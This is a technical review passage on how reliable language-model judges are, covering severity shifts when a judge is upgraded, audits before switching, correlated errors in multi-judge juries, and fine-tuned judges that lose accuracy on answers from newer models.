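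Sunkavalli applied the same kind of paired t-test to the judges. With 20 essays scored by both versions, it detected four of the five version changes at least 86 percent of the time, with false alarms in about 5 percent of cases. The 19-point change between the Opus versions required about 100 essays. If the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 50 points across essays, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of 11 points, so a shift of 19 is hard to distinguish from noise. With 100 essays the standard error is 5. Kappa was less sensitive, detecting even the 133-point Sonnet shift only 77 percent of the time on 20 essays. The t-test can be run without human scores, and without access to the old version if the team kept that version's scores.

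The choice of essays can bias the test. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, point out that testing programs often select old answers by their old scores, for example an equal number from each score level. They add that the same problem arises when a new automated scoring engine replaces an old one. If a team picks mostly essays with top marks from the old judge, some of those marks will be too high by chance, so the average will probably fall on rescoring even if the judge hasn't changed.

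Their solution is to group essays by their first score. For all essays that first received a 4, for example, the team compares the second scores given at the time with the new scores. Luck in the first score affects both sets equally, so any remaining difference points to drift. The team repeats this for every score level and combines the results. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, this method was effective and the usual paired test was not. For a judge model, the second scores are easy to get, but the team has to run the old version twice while it is still available.

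## Replacing a judge with its next version on research proposals and paired answers

*LLM Judges as Raters* found that severity shifted at every version change, but its judges all ran on one company's platform, whose software could have caused part of the shift. Zhang and Yang, who proposed the model of version changes described earlier, largely avoided this problem by running open-weight judges on fixed copies of the weights. They tested three replacements that a team might treat as routine maintenance: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2. The Qwen and Mistral models stayed the same size, while Gemma grew from 27 to 31 billion parameters. Each replacement changed the scores differently, and only Qwen's change was mainly a shift in severity.

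### Research proposals with known flaws

The judges scored 348 machine-learning research proposals from the collection described in *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each proposal consists of the hypothesis and experimental plan, without the results, that a language model extracted from a paper submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026. The peer reviewers' soundness scores serve as the reference for quality, but they are imperfect because the reviewers had read the full papers and knew how the experiments turned out.

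Language models tend to be too generous with these proposals. Ho and colleagues found that 12 models, on average, judged 74 percent of the weak ones to be sound. When told to assume a proposal was weak unless it was clearly strong, the models approved only 20 percent of the weak proposals, but also only 36 percent of the sound ones.

Zhang and Yang set aside 48 proposals as anchors: 12 sound ones, 12 flawed ones and 24 chosen without regard to quality. The other 300 formed the pool. All six judges used the same rubric and ran at temperature 0.6. The researchers registered their main tests before collecting the scores.

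### Shifts, order and separation

The table compares the two versions of each judge. Shifts are in standard deviations of the scores, and a plus sign means the new version scored higher. Separation is the difference between the average scores of the sound and the flawed anchors, divided by the spread within each group. Turnover is the share of the top 30 percent of proposals that drops out when the pool is scored again.

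| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on anchors | +0.31 | −0.30 | +0.65 |
| Shift on pool | +0.33 | −0.11 | +0.45 |
| Separation | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Kendall's tau, old against new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Tau, old version run twice | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Tau, new version run twice | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Turnover, old against new | 37% | 39% | 59% |
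| Turnover, old version run twice | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Turnover, new version run twice | 29% | 11% | 3% |

Qwen 3.6 was clearly more lenient than its predecessor, so newer judges aren't always stricter, as many developers expect them to be. Gemma 4 looked stricter on the anchors, but its shift on the pool was small enough to be due to chance.

Recent commercial models have often become stricter, though. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62 percent of 183 randomly drawn papers on the accept side of the scale, while Opus 5.5 rated only 10 percent of them there. No paper moved from reject to accept. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15 percent with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. But on a smaller sample it rose from 46 percent with Opus 4.7 to 54 percent with Opus 4.8, so a team can't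 predict the next shift from the last one.

### How much of the turnover is noise

Changing the Qwen version replaced 37 percent of the judge's top 30 percent. Rerunning the old version replaced 24 percent, and rerunning the new version replaced 29 percent, so the version change added about 12 points to the average turnover from rerunning the same version. If two judges picked their top 30 percent at random, the turnover would be 70 percent on average.

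The paper's turnover figures are inconsistent. Its appendix puts the excess over the same-version average at 12 points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral, which implies turnovers of 38, 52 and 34 percent. Qwen's figure is almost the same as in the table, and Gemma's is well above the noise in both places. Mistral's turnover could be 59 percent, as in the table, or 34 percent, which is below the old version's 38 percent turnover against itself. The figures probably differ because the new Mistral gave nearly all proposals the same score, so the tie-breaking rule decides which ones make the top 30 percent.

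That also explains why the new Mistral replaced only 3 percent of its own selection. A team that compared the two versions by repeatability would have considered the update a great improvement.

The amount of noise can also change with the version. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 as judges on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. On a repeat run, one version changed 5 percent of its verdicts and the other 15 percent. The two versions disagreed about which system ranked higher in about 5 of 45 pairs.

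### A shift, a reordering and a collapse

The change in Qwen's scores comes closest to a constant shift. Its scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation on both the anchors and the pool, and its tau between versions was only slightly below the values for repeated runs. Zhang and Yang also had both versions score the pool a second time. The changes in each proposal's score correlated at only 0.25 with the changes from the first time, so most of the variation in these changes was noise.

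For Gemma, this correlation was 0.81. The new version consistently lowered the scores of weaker proposals and raised those of stronger ones. When the researchers divided the pool into thirds by the reviewers' overall ratings, scores fell by 0.80 standard deviations in the weakest third and rose by 0.20 in the middle third and 0.43 in the strongest. These changes largely cancel out, so the average barely moved.

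This reversal, which the paper presents as its clearest evidence against a simple correction, could also come from a steeper slope that lowers the scores of weak proposals and raises those of strong ones without changing their order. Tau is better evidence that the order changed. It was 0.51 between the versions, far below the 0.70 and 0.82 for repeated runs. The new Gemma scored longer proposals relatively higher, but length doesn't seem to be the cause, because shortening 24 of the most affected proposals by about 30 percent left the difference between the versions unchanged.

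The reordering was probably an improvement. The new Gemma's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. Gemma's separation nearly quadrupled, and Qwen's improved too. A new version can therefore be a better judge even if its scores aren't comparable with the old version's.

Mistral-Small 3.2 distinguished less between proposals than the old version did, giving 93 percent of the pool the same score and leaving 86 percent of all pairs tied. The software was working normally, since every response contained a readable score, and the written justifications were specific to each proposal. When prompted only to list defects, the new version listed slightly more for flawed anchors than for sound ones (8.75 against 8.0 on average), whereas the old version had listed slightly fewer for the flawed ones. The new version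 could therefore still detect some differences in quality, but its scores no longer reflected them.

Changing the temperature didn't help, but rewording the rubric did. With the original wording, 88 to 90 percent of anchor scores fell on one value. A paraphrase lowered this to between 50 and 73 percent, and at temperature 0 it raised separation from 0.44 to 1.64, higher than the old version reached with either wording. The collapse therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a team could try a different wording before rejecting the new version. Zhang and Yang did not run this test on Qwen and Gemma, so the shifts in those models may also depend partly on the wording.

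### Giving both versions the same facts

A new version of a model might score a proposal differently from the old one because its training data contains more relevant information. If so, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang tested this on 128 proposals by adding a short list of facts about each proposal to the prompt. As a control, they ran each judge again with a similar list of facts that were relevant to the field but uninformative about the proposal, such as a general description of reinforcement learning.

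| Gap between old and new version, in standard deviations | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| No added facts | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Facts about the proposal | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Uninformative facts | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The uninformative facts closed more of the gap than the real ones, so adding a list seems to affect the scores regardless of its content. With both pairs of judges combined, the real facts closed the gap by 0.09 standard deviations less than the uninformative ones. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.19 less to 0.01 more, so any benefit from the content is probably very small.

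This rules out the explanation that the versions disagree because one of them misses basic facts about a proposal, but they may still differ in expertise. In the paper's example, the facts mostly restate the plan, and across the sample they touched on only about 5 percent of the weaknesses reviewers had identified. A model with better knowledge of the research literature could still draw different conclusions from the same facts.

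The researchers also gave the judges lists of defects based on the reviewers' criticisms. On flawed proposals, this seemed to narrow the gap for Qwen, but the combined result was inconclusive, and an attempt to replicate a promising exploratory result on Mistral found no effect. Lists taken from a different proposal lowered the old Qwen's scores for sound proposals by 0.95 points and the new Qwen's by only 0.30, which suggests that criticism that did not apply affected the old version more.

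The old and new versions often differ in their criticism as well as their scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash compared the two versions' justifications for proposals whose score had changed by at least one point, and classified the assessment as unchanged in 46 percent of cases for Qwen, 19 percent for Gemma and 16 percent for Mistral. The new Qwen cited 0.77 more defects per proposal than the old one but gave higher scores. No human checked these classifications, though they correlated with the score changes.

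Guo tested the role of the written criticism more directly, by swapping it between versions. Guo removed all scores and recommendations from the reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5, then had each version rate both sets of reviews without seeing the papers. Replacing Opus 4.6's reviews with Opus 5.5's lowered the share of accepted papers by 35 percentage points, averaged over both raters, while the total gap between the versions on these 79 papers was 51 points. More of the gap therefore came from what the new version wrote than from how strictly it rated a given text. After another model had rewritten the reviews in a neutral form, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and those by Opus 4.6 listed 12. Opus 5.5 rated the same reviews more leniently than Opus 4.6 did, although it rated them more strictly when it could also see the paper.

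Telling the judge to accept roughly the top 30 percent of papers did not fix the problem either. Opus 4.6 accepted 92 percent, and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 percent.

### What a monotone map can repair

Calibration usually relies on a monotone map, a rule that converts old scores to new ones without reversing their order, such as adding a constant. Such a map can correct the average even when the new version ranks the texts differently, which makes the correction look more successful than it is.

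Suppose the old judge gave proposals A and B scores of 6 and 5, and the new judge gives them 5 and 7. The average rises from 5.5 to 6. Adding 0.5 to the old scores reproduces the new average but gives A 6.5 and B 5.5, so both are off by 1.5 points and still in the wrong order. No monotone map can put B above A. The closest fit gives both a 6, which reduces each error to 1 point but creates a tie. Isotonic regression, a common calibration method, gives this result because it fits the closest non-decreasing curve to the data. More anchors can't solve the problem, because the old score alone doesn't determine the new one, as in the earlier example of soundness and clarity.

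Zhang and Yang tried to predict the new scores with a straight line fitted to 24 anchor proposals. They required it to remove at least two-thirds of the average gap on other proposals, and it failed for both Qwen and Gemma. The Qwen correction turned a gap of 0.175 standard deviations into one of 0.201 in the opposite direction. The Gemma correction increased the gap from 0.055 to 0.743. The old Gemma had given all the anchors scores between 6 and 8, too narrow a range for estimating a slope.

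Fitting the line to a random sample of the pool worked better for Qwen. With a sample of 80 proposals, the median correction removed 81 percent of the average gap for Qwen and 25 percent for Gemma. The benefit for individual proposals was small even for Qwen, where a line fitted to 40 anchors reduced the average error from 0.83 to 0.81 points. For Gemma, every conversion the researchers tried was worse on individual proposals than leaving the old scores unchanged.

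The paper also reports that a line fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8 percent of the variation in the gaps between individual proposals. For Qwen, this is weak evidence of an order change, because most of that variation was noise, which no conversion could predict. For Gemma, the gaps were repeatable, so the line's poor fit suggests that the old scores lack some information.

### An audit before the switch

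Zhang and Yang propose that teams run the old and new versions of the judge on a set of anchor texts before using the new one, and then ask three questions in order. The anchors should include both sound and flawed texts from the team's own field.

| Question | Threshold | Action if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge lost resolution? | More than half of its scores on one value, or separation below 0.30 | Withhold it |
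| Has the order changed? | Tau between versions is lower than for repeated runs of either version | Rescore the old texts, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin changed? | The versions disagree about passing more than 10 percent of the texts | Calibrate |

The order of the questions matters because calibrating a judge that gives everything the same score would be useless. The researchers estimate that the procedure takes about 200 calls. They also estimate that about 24 anchors are enough if the new judge works properly, but that detecting a collapse from separation alone takes at least 40. Even with all 48 anchors, separation revealed the collapsed Mistral in only 51 percent of resamples. The share of scores that fall on a single value is a much more reliable warning sign.

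The researchers formalized the thresholds after seeing much of the data, so it's no surprise that the thresholds fit the three original pairs. They then fixed the thresholds and tested two pairs of commercial models, which took 288 calls each. The pass mark was a score of 6.

| | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average anchor score | 5.96 to 5.25 | 4.75 to 5.48 |
| Shift in standard deviations | −0.45 | +0.42 |
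| Separation | 3.52 to 3.11 | 1.78 to 2.12 |
| Disagreement at the pass mark | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Result of the audit | Calibrate | Calibrate |

Both judges kept their resolution, but their scores shifted enough to require calibration. The DeepSeek change was from a cheaper model to a more capable one of the same generation, not to a new release. The researchers didn't score the rest of the proposals with that pair of models, so they don't know whether calibration would have helped.

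The GPT pair also scored 220 proposals from the pool. The shift between versions was −0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions gave different pass decisions on 33 percent of the proposals, far more than expected from the anchors. Calibrating on the anchors cut this disagreement to 19 percent. It did not change which proposals were in the top 30 percent, because a monotone map keeps the order of the old scores.

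These tests used only the audit's thresholds for separation and for disagreement at the pass mark. The GPT change would also count as a reordering if the question about order were applied literally, because tau on the anchors was 0.85 between the versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for repeated runs. So would the Qwen change, which the researchers treat as a case for calibration. Drops in tau this small may not justify rescoring every text, so the rule needs a minimum drop that accounts for sampling error.

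### The same judges on computer code

Zhang and Yang repeated the comparison on 48 short pieces of Python code, half correct and half with a known bug. Mistral-Small 3.2 worked properly on this task. It scored much more leniently, with its average rising from 5.04 to 6.83, but its separation stayed almost the same (1.66 to 1.50), and only 31 percent of its scores fell on the most common value.

Qwen's shift nearly disappeared, with a rise of 0.08 standard deviations that could be due to chance. Gemma's average didn't clearly move either, but its separation rose from 1.61 to 4.64, much as it had on the proposals. A team that audited only on proposals would have rejected a Mistral update that was usable for reviewing code, as long as the team adjusted for its leniency. Testing the update only on code would have been worse, because the team would have had no warning of the collapse on proposals.

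### Upgrades on paired answers

Many judges choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. A uniform change in severity doesn't affect these choices because it applies to both answers. If accuracy changes between versions, the judge must be weighing the answers differently or favoring the answer shown first or second more or less than before.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared two ways of upgrading a judge. The first was moving to larger models in the Qwen3 family, from 1.7 billion parameters to 4, 14 and 32 billion. The second was adopting successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax (M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7). They used four datasets with human labels. Three contain paired answers, and the fourth, Judge's Verdict, contains single answers to technical questions, graded on a three-level scale.

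| Dataset | Examples | Qwen3 1.7B accuracy | Qwen3 32B accuracy | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46% | 68% | GLM-5.1, 90% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 78% | 77% | MiniMax-M2.7, 86% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 63% | 69% | mimo-v2-pro, 74% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 60% | 53% | GLM-5.1, 68% |

Moving from the Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to the one with 4 billion raised accuracy from 46 to 62 percent on LLMBar, whose examples are designed to mislead judges, but did not improve it on PandaLM. After correction for 18 tests, this was the only step that improved accuracy significantly, and it did so only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points between successive MiniMax releases, and none of these changes was significant.

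Two versions of a judge can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. The significance test compares how many verdicts the new version corrects with how many it newly gets wrong. If the new version corrects 40 verdicts and gets 40 others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though 80 verdicts have changed. Yang and colleagues therefore show that the MiniMax releases were about equally accurate, but not that a team could switch from one to another in the middle of a study.

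In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) counted the verdicts that became wrong when a newer model replaced the judge. Their judges graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1, but it got 5.7 percent of cases wrong that the older version had graded correctly. The effect of an upgrade also depended on the prompt. On one dataset, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement with the human grades from 56 to 36 percent under a direct prompt, but raised it from 39 to 45 percent under a prompt that broke the task into questions.

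The stronger judges in the study by Yang and colleagues were also less biased. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers in LLMBar, Qwen3 1.7B changed 32 percent of its verdicts and the MiniMax models changed 12 to 15 percent. Meaningless padding in an answer also affected the stronger judges less. A team still has to present the answers in both orders, because swapping them changed at least 12 percent of even the MiniMax models' verdicts.

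### Why juries of judges add so little

A team could try to make a judge more accurate by running it several times and taking the majority verdict. If the errors are independent, a judge that is right 80 percent of the time would be right 90 percent of the time with three votes and 94 percent with five.

The votes of one model are far from independent, because it tends to make the same mistake every time. Yang and colleagues describe this with a beta-binomial model. For each question, the judge has some probability q of voting correctly, and q varies between questions according to a beta distribution with parameters

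α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1)

where p is the judge's overall accuracy and ρ is the correlation between errors in repeated votes. If ρ is close to 0, q is about the same for every question and extra votes help. If ρ is close to 1, the judge is almost always right on some questions and almost always wrong on the others, so another vote adds nothing.

On LLMBar, the correlation between votes (ρ) was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen judges. If a single vote is 80 percent accurate and ρ is 0.7, the model predicts an accuracy of 80.5 percent for three votes and 80.7 percent for five. Predictions that assumed independent votes had a median error of 8 to 9 percentage points, while predictions corrected for correlation were off by less than one. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers estimated ρ from the same votes.

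Combining different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between errors)

where k is the number of judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges counted for 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Their majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, while the best single judge reached 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap.

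Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three models from different companies. Their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Adding weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading models raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the accuracy of the majority rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The first three models alone reached 93.3 percent, so greater independence helps little if it comes from judges that are often wrong.

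A jury made up of copies of the same judge doesn't protect a team from a version change either. If a new version weighs soundness more heavily, all five copies will too, and their majority vote will shift just as a single vote would. Confirming a result with another company's judge is a stronger check, but it depends on which judge the team picks. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han, 2026) had five judges from three providers rank nine chatbots on 4,000 comparisons that people had already voted on. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.89 for the best judge and 0.17 for the worst. When two judges from different providers agreed on a conclusion, it matched the human votes more often than a single judge's conclusion did, but only because requiring agreement filtered out the errors of one poor judge.

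## Judges fine-tuned on the answers of older models

A team can avoid version changes by downloading a judge and never replacing it. The judge then gives a given text the same score every time, apart from noise between runs. But it may make more mistakes on answers from newer chatbots than on the older answers it learned from.

A judge's accuracy is an average over the texts it scores, so it can change even when the judge's weights stay the same. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of arithmetic slips and 60 percent of errors in reasoning. If an older model makes equal numbers of each, the judge catches 75 percent of its errors. If only a fifth of a newer model's errors are slips and the rest are errors in reasoning, the same judge catches 66 percent of them.

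Lower accuracy also makes differences between systems look smaller. If system A gives the better answer in a share w of comparisons, and the judge is right with probability a whichever system is better, A's measured win rate is

w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − a)

If the true win rate is 70 percent, a judge that is right 80 percent of the time gives a measured win rate of 62 percent, and one that is right 70 percent of the time gives 58 percent. A team could conclude that its latest improvement was smaller than the previous one when only the judge's accuracy had changed.

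### Training on labeled pairs

*On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge's accuracy changes with the age of the answers. Its main dataset, DeepScaleR, contains 40,000 olympiad-style math problems with known answers. Several language models, called generators, each attempted every problem 20 times. The researchers paired correct attempts with incorrect ones, so they knew which was better without asking human raters. Both attempts in a pair came from the same generator, so a judge couldn't succeed by preferring one generator's style.

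GPT-4o, the teacher model, then compared each pair several times, writing an explanation and a verdict each time. The researchers kept only pairs on which it had reached both right and wrong verdicts, which removed the easiest and hardest cases. About 70,000 training examples remained for each group of generators.

They trained judges on these examples in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the teacher's explanations that end in the right verdict. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses the wrong ones. For a right judgment y⁺ and a wrong judgment y⁻ of the same pair, it reduces

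−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability under the judge in training, π₀ is the probability under the model before training, and σ converts any number into a probability. The loss falls as the right judgment gains probability relative to the wrong one, and a larger β keeps the judge closer to the model before training. The third method adds the SFT and DPO losses with equal weight.

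### Older and newer generators

Singh and colleagues sorted the generators into two groups by how often they solved the problems. The weaker group, which represents older models and includes Gemma 2 and Qwen2, succeeded in about 25 percent of attempts. The stronger group, which includes Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, succeeded in about 45 percent. A model's success rate depends on its size as well as its age, so the split only approximates one between older and newer models.

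The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B, and never trained a judge on its own base model's answers. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the right answer in both orders, so guessing would score 25 percent. Each test set had about 2,500 pairs, so an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about one percentage point.

Four differences in accuracy describe the results:

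- *Future-proofing* is a judge's accuracy on newer answers minus its accuracy on older ones, after training on older answers.
- *Refresh advantage* is the gain on newer answers from training on newer instead of older answers.
- *Backward compatibility* is the change on older answers from the same switch in training data.
- *Compatibility shift* is a judge's accuracy on older answers minus its accuracy on newer ones, after training on newer answers.

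The table gives these figures in percentage points, for questions that were not in the training data. The first column of numbers is the accuracy of the judge trained and tested on older answers.

| Judge and method | Accuracy, older answers | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility | Compatibility shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 46.1% | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
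| Llama 8B, DPO | 39.4% | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama 8B, SFT+DPO | 58.5% | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | 45.9% | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | 56.4% | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT+DPO | 56.7% | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | 47.5% | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral 24B, DPO | 68.6% | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
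| Mistral 24B, SFT+DPO | 71.4% | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

These figures come from the paper's raw accuracies, which don't always match its text. For example, the text reports a refresh advantage of 7.6 points for Mistral 24B under DPO, but that is the figure for Ministral 8B under the combined method.

### Why newer answers are harder to judge

All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 3.6 points on average. The old training data may not be the cause, because the three base models also did worse on newer answers before any fine-tuning, by 3.5 points on average. Stronger models probably make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to catch.

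The refresh advantage is better evidence because it compares two judges on the same newer answers. It was positive in all nine cases and averaged 4.1 points. The SFT gains were small enough that some may be due to chance, but those with DPO or the combined method were all at least 4 points.

The same retraining cost only 1.1 points on older answers. A simple model can account for this asymmetry. Suppose that training on the same kind of answers as the test is worth m points, and that newer answers are better training material for any test, worth b points. Then

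m + b = 4.1 and m − b = 1.1

so m is 2.6 and b is 1.5. On this reading, retrained judges lose something on older answers because the match is worse, but gain back more than half of it from better training data. Perhaps learning to spot subtle mistakes also helps with obvious ones.

In their ICLR 2026 abstract, Singh and colleagues describe backward compatibility as relatively easy and report that DPO-trained judges consistently improve. The table supports the first claim better than the second. With DPO alone, the two smaller judges improved by less than a point on older answers, and Mistral 24B got worse by 2.3 points.

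DPO's clearer benefit is higher overall accuracy. When trained on older answers, Mistral 24B judged 65 percent of the newer pairs correctly with DPO and 47 percent with SFT. The SFT judge was also much less accurate on older answers, which is the only reason its future-proofing score looks better (−0.9 against DPO's −3.2). The exception was Llama, for which SFT alone beat DPO alone, though the combined method beat both.

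In a repeat of the experiment on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects and depends more on knowledge, the two Mistral judges lost only 0.1 to 1.8 points of accuracy on newer answers. Retraining raised their accuracy by 1.3 to 4.4 points on newer answers and changed it by between −0.2 and +1.4 points on older ones. How much accuracy an outdated judge loses therefore depends on the subject, and a team can't take that figure from a published average.

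### Unseen questions

New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than new generators did. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of new questions by comparing each judge's accuracy on questions left out of training with its accuracy on new answers to questions it had trained on. The answers came from the same group of generators as in training.

| Change on unseen questions, in points | SFT | DPO | SFT+DPO |
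|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, older answers | −2.1 | −4.5 | −4.9 |
| Llama 8B, newer answers | −4.2 | −2.8 | −5.9 |
| Ministral 8B, older answers | −2.1 | −4.6 | −4.7 |
| Ministral 8B, newer answers | +0.6 | −5.5 | −6.4 |
| Mistral 24B, older answers | −4.7 | −8.0 | −5.5 |
| Mistral 24B, newer answers | −2.4 | −9.4 | −10.2 |

Before training, the base models' scores on the two sets of questions differed by at most 1.7 points, so the unseen questions were not much harder. A likelier cause is that the judges had memorized solutions. Each training pair contains a correct answer, and a judge that has memorized it can pick the right attempt without checking the reasoning. This would also explain why the largest model, which can memorize the most, usually had the largest drop. On MMLU-Pro the drops were smaller, between 1.1 and 4.5 points.

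The combined method brought Mistral 24B to 81 percent accuracy on newer answers to familiar questions, but only 71 percent on unseen questions. A team that validates its judge on familiar questions will therefore overestimate the judge's accuracy on new ones.

### Continual training

A team can train its existing judge a little further on newer answers instead of training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO. The table shows accuracy on older answers first, then on newer ones.

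| Judge | Older answers only | Older, then newer | Newer answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 39.4%, 33.9% | 40.1%, 37.2% | 39.6%, 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.4%, 54.9% | 55.3%, 54.8% | 57.2%, 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 68.6%, 65.4% | 66.8%, 66.1% | 66.3%, 69.7% |

Continual training recovered almost half of the refresh advantage for Llama, a sixth for Mistral 24B and none for Ministral. The paper concludes that retraining from scratch has almost no advantage over continual training for the two Mistral judges, but the advantage is 4.3 and 3.7 points going by the accuracies it reports.

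The gap in accuracy between older and newer answers narrowed for all three judges, which the paper defines as better future-proofing. For Ministral, the gap narrowed only because accuracy on older answers fell. A team should therefore look at both accuracies as well as the gap.

More training might have recovered more, since the continual judges made one pass over the newer answers and the judges trained from scratch made three. The results also depended on β, which is 1 in the table. With β = 0.1, Mistral 24B was less accurate on both kinds of answers after the extra training than before it.

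### General models and a change of generator

Judges that are only prompted, not trained for judging, can also lose accuracy when the generator changes. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) had seven judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose between a correct answer and a flawed one. Sonnet 4.5 then wrote new flawed answers to 200 of the questions, with the same types of error. Accuracy fell for all seven judges, by 17.8 points on average, although GPT-4o had rated the errors in both sets as about equally subtle. The judges' ranking mostly stayed the same, so a team could still have used the old answers to choose a judge, but not to predict its accuracy on the new ones.

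*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that judges of the novelty of research ideas generally did worse when models had written the unoriginal ideas, but ideas from GPT-5 lowered their performance about as much as ideas from the later GPT-5.4. A newer generator isn't always harder to judge, so release dates are a poor guide to when a judge needs checking.

### Fine-tuned and prompted judges on other datasets

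Singh and colleagues trained and tested each judge on the same type of problem. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) also tested their judges on a dataset made differently from the training data. They fine-tuned 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Latxa, a Llama model adapted to Basque, on English, Spanish and Basque versions of the Feedback Collection. This dataset has 100,000 answers with rubrics and scores from 1 to 5, all generated with GPT models.

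The familiar test was RECON, for which GPT-4o wrote 500 answers intended to deserve particular scores. The unfamiliar test was FLASK, which has 2,000 answers, each scored by three people. The table gives the English results, with error measured as the mean squared difference from the human score.

| Judge | Correlation, RECON | Correlation, FLASK | Error, FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 8B, prompted | 0.53 | 0.30 | 3.16 |
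| Latxa 8B, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.39 | 3.84 |
| Latxa 70B, prompted | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.48 |
| Latxa 70B, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.44 | 3.02 |
| Prometheus 2, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.48 | 1.94 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.84 | 0.68 | 1.37 |

Based on RECON alone, one would choose the fine-tuned 70B model over GPT-5.2. But the 70B model's correlation on FLASK fell from 0.59 before fine-tuning to 0.44 after. Another table in the paper gives the earlier figure as 0.52, which is still higher than 0.44. The Spanish and Basque correlations also fell.

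Part of every judge's drop comes from the change of labels, since human scores are noisier than the scores GPT-4o was told to aim for. But GPT-5.2's correlation fell by only 0.16, compared with 0.46 for the fine-tuned 70B model.

On FLASK, fine-tuning improved the 8B model's correlation with human scores but increased its error, so it ranked the answers better while its scores moved further from the human ones. The 70B model gave more answers the top score with each pass over the training data. Its agreement with people rose slightly for conciseness and readability but fell for factuality and logical correctness, so it may have learned what a good answer looks like at the expense of checking the content.

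Earlier studies found similar results. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that fine-tuned judges beat GPT-4 on their own test sets but could not replace it in general. In *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (2025), a two-billion-parameter judge fine-tuned on charts did worse than its untuned base model at judging captions of molecule images.

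The accuracy of prompted judges still varies between datasets. *SLMJury* (2026) found that Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model with no judge training, was right about 90 percent of the time across eight benchmarks. But the best judges scored 92 to 97 percent on math and only 76 to 80 percent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Prompted models also don't always beat reward models. On a benchmark of writing preferences in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), reward models averaged 58.2 percent accuracy and 14 prompted language models averaged 53.9 percent. Both averages are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the result is better evidence that style is hard to judge than that one kind of judge is preferable.

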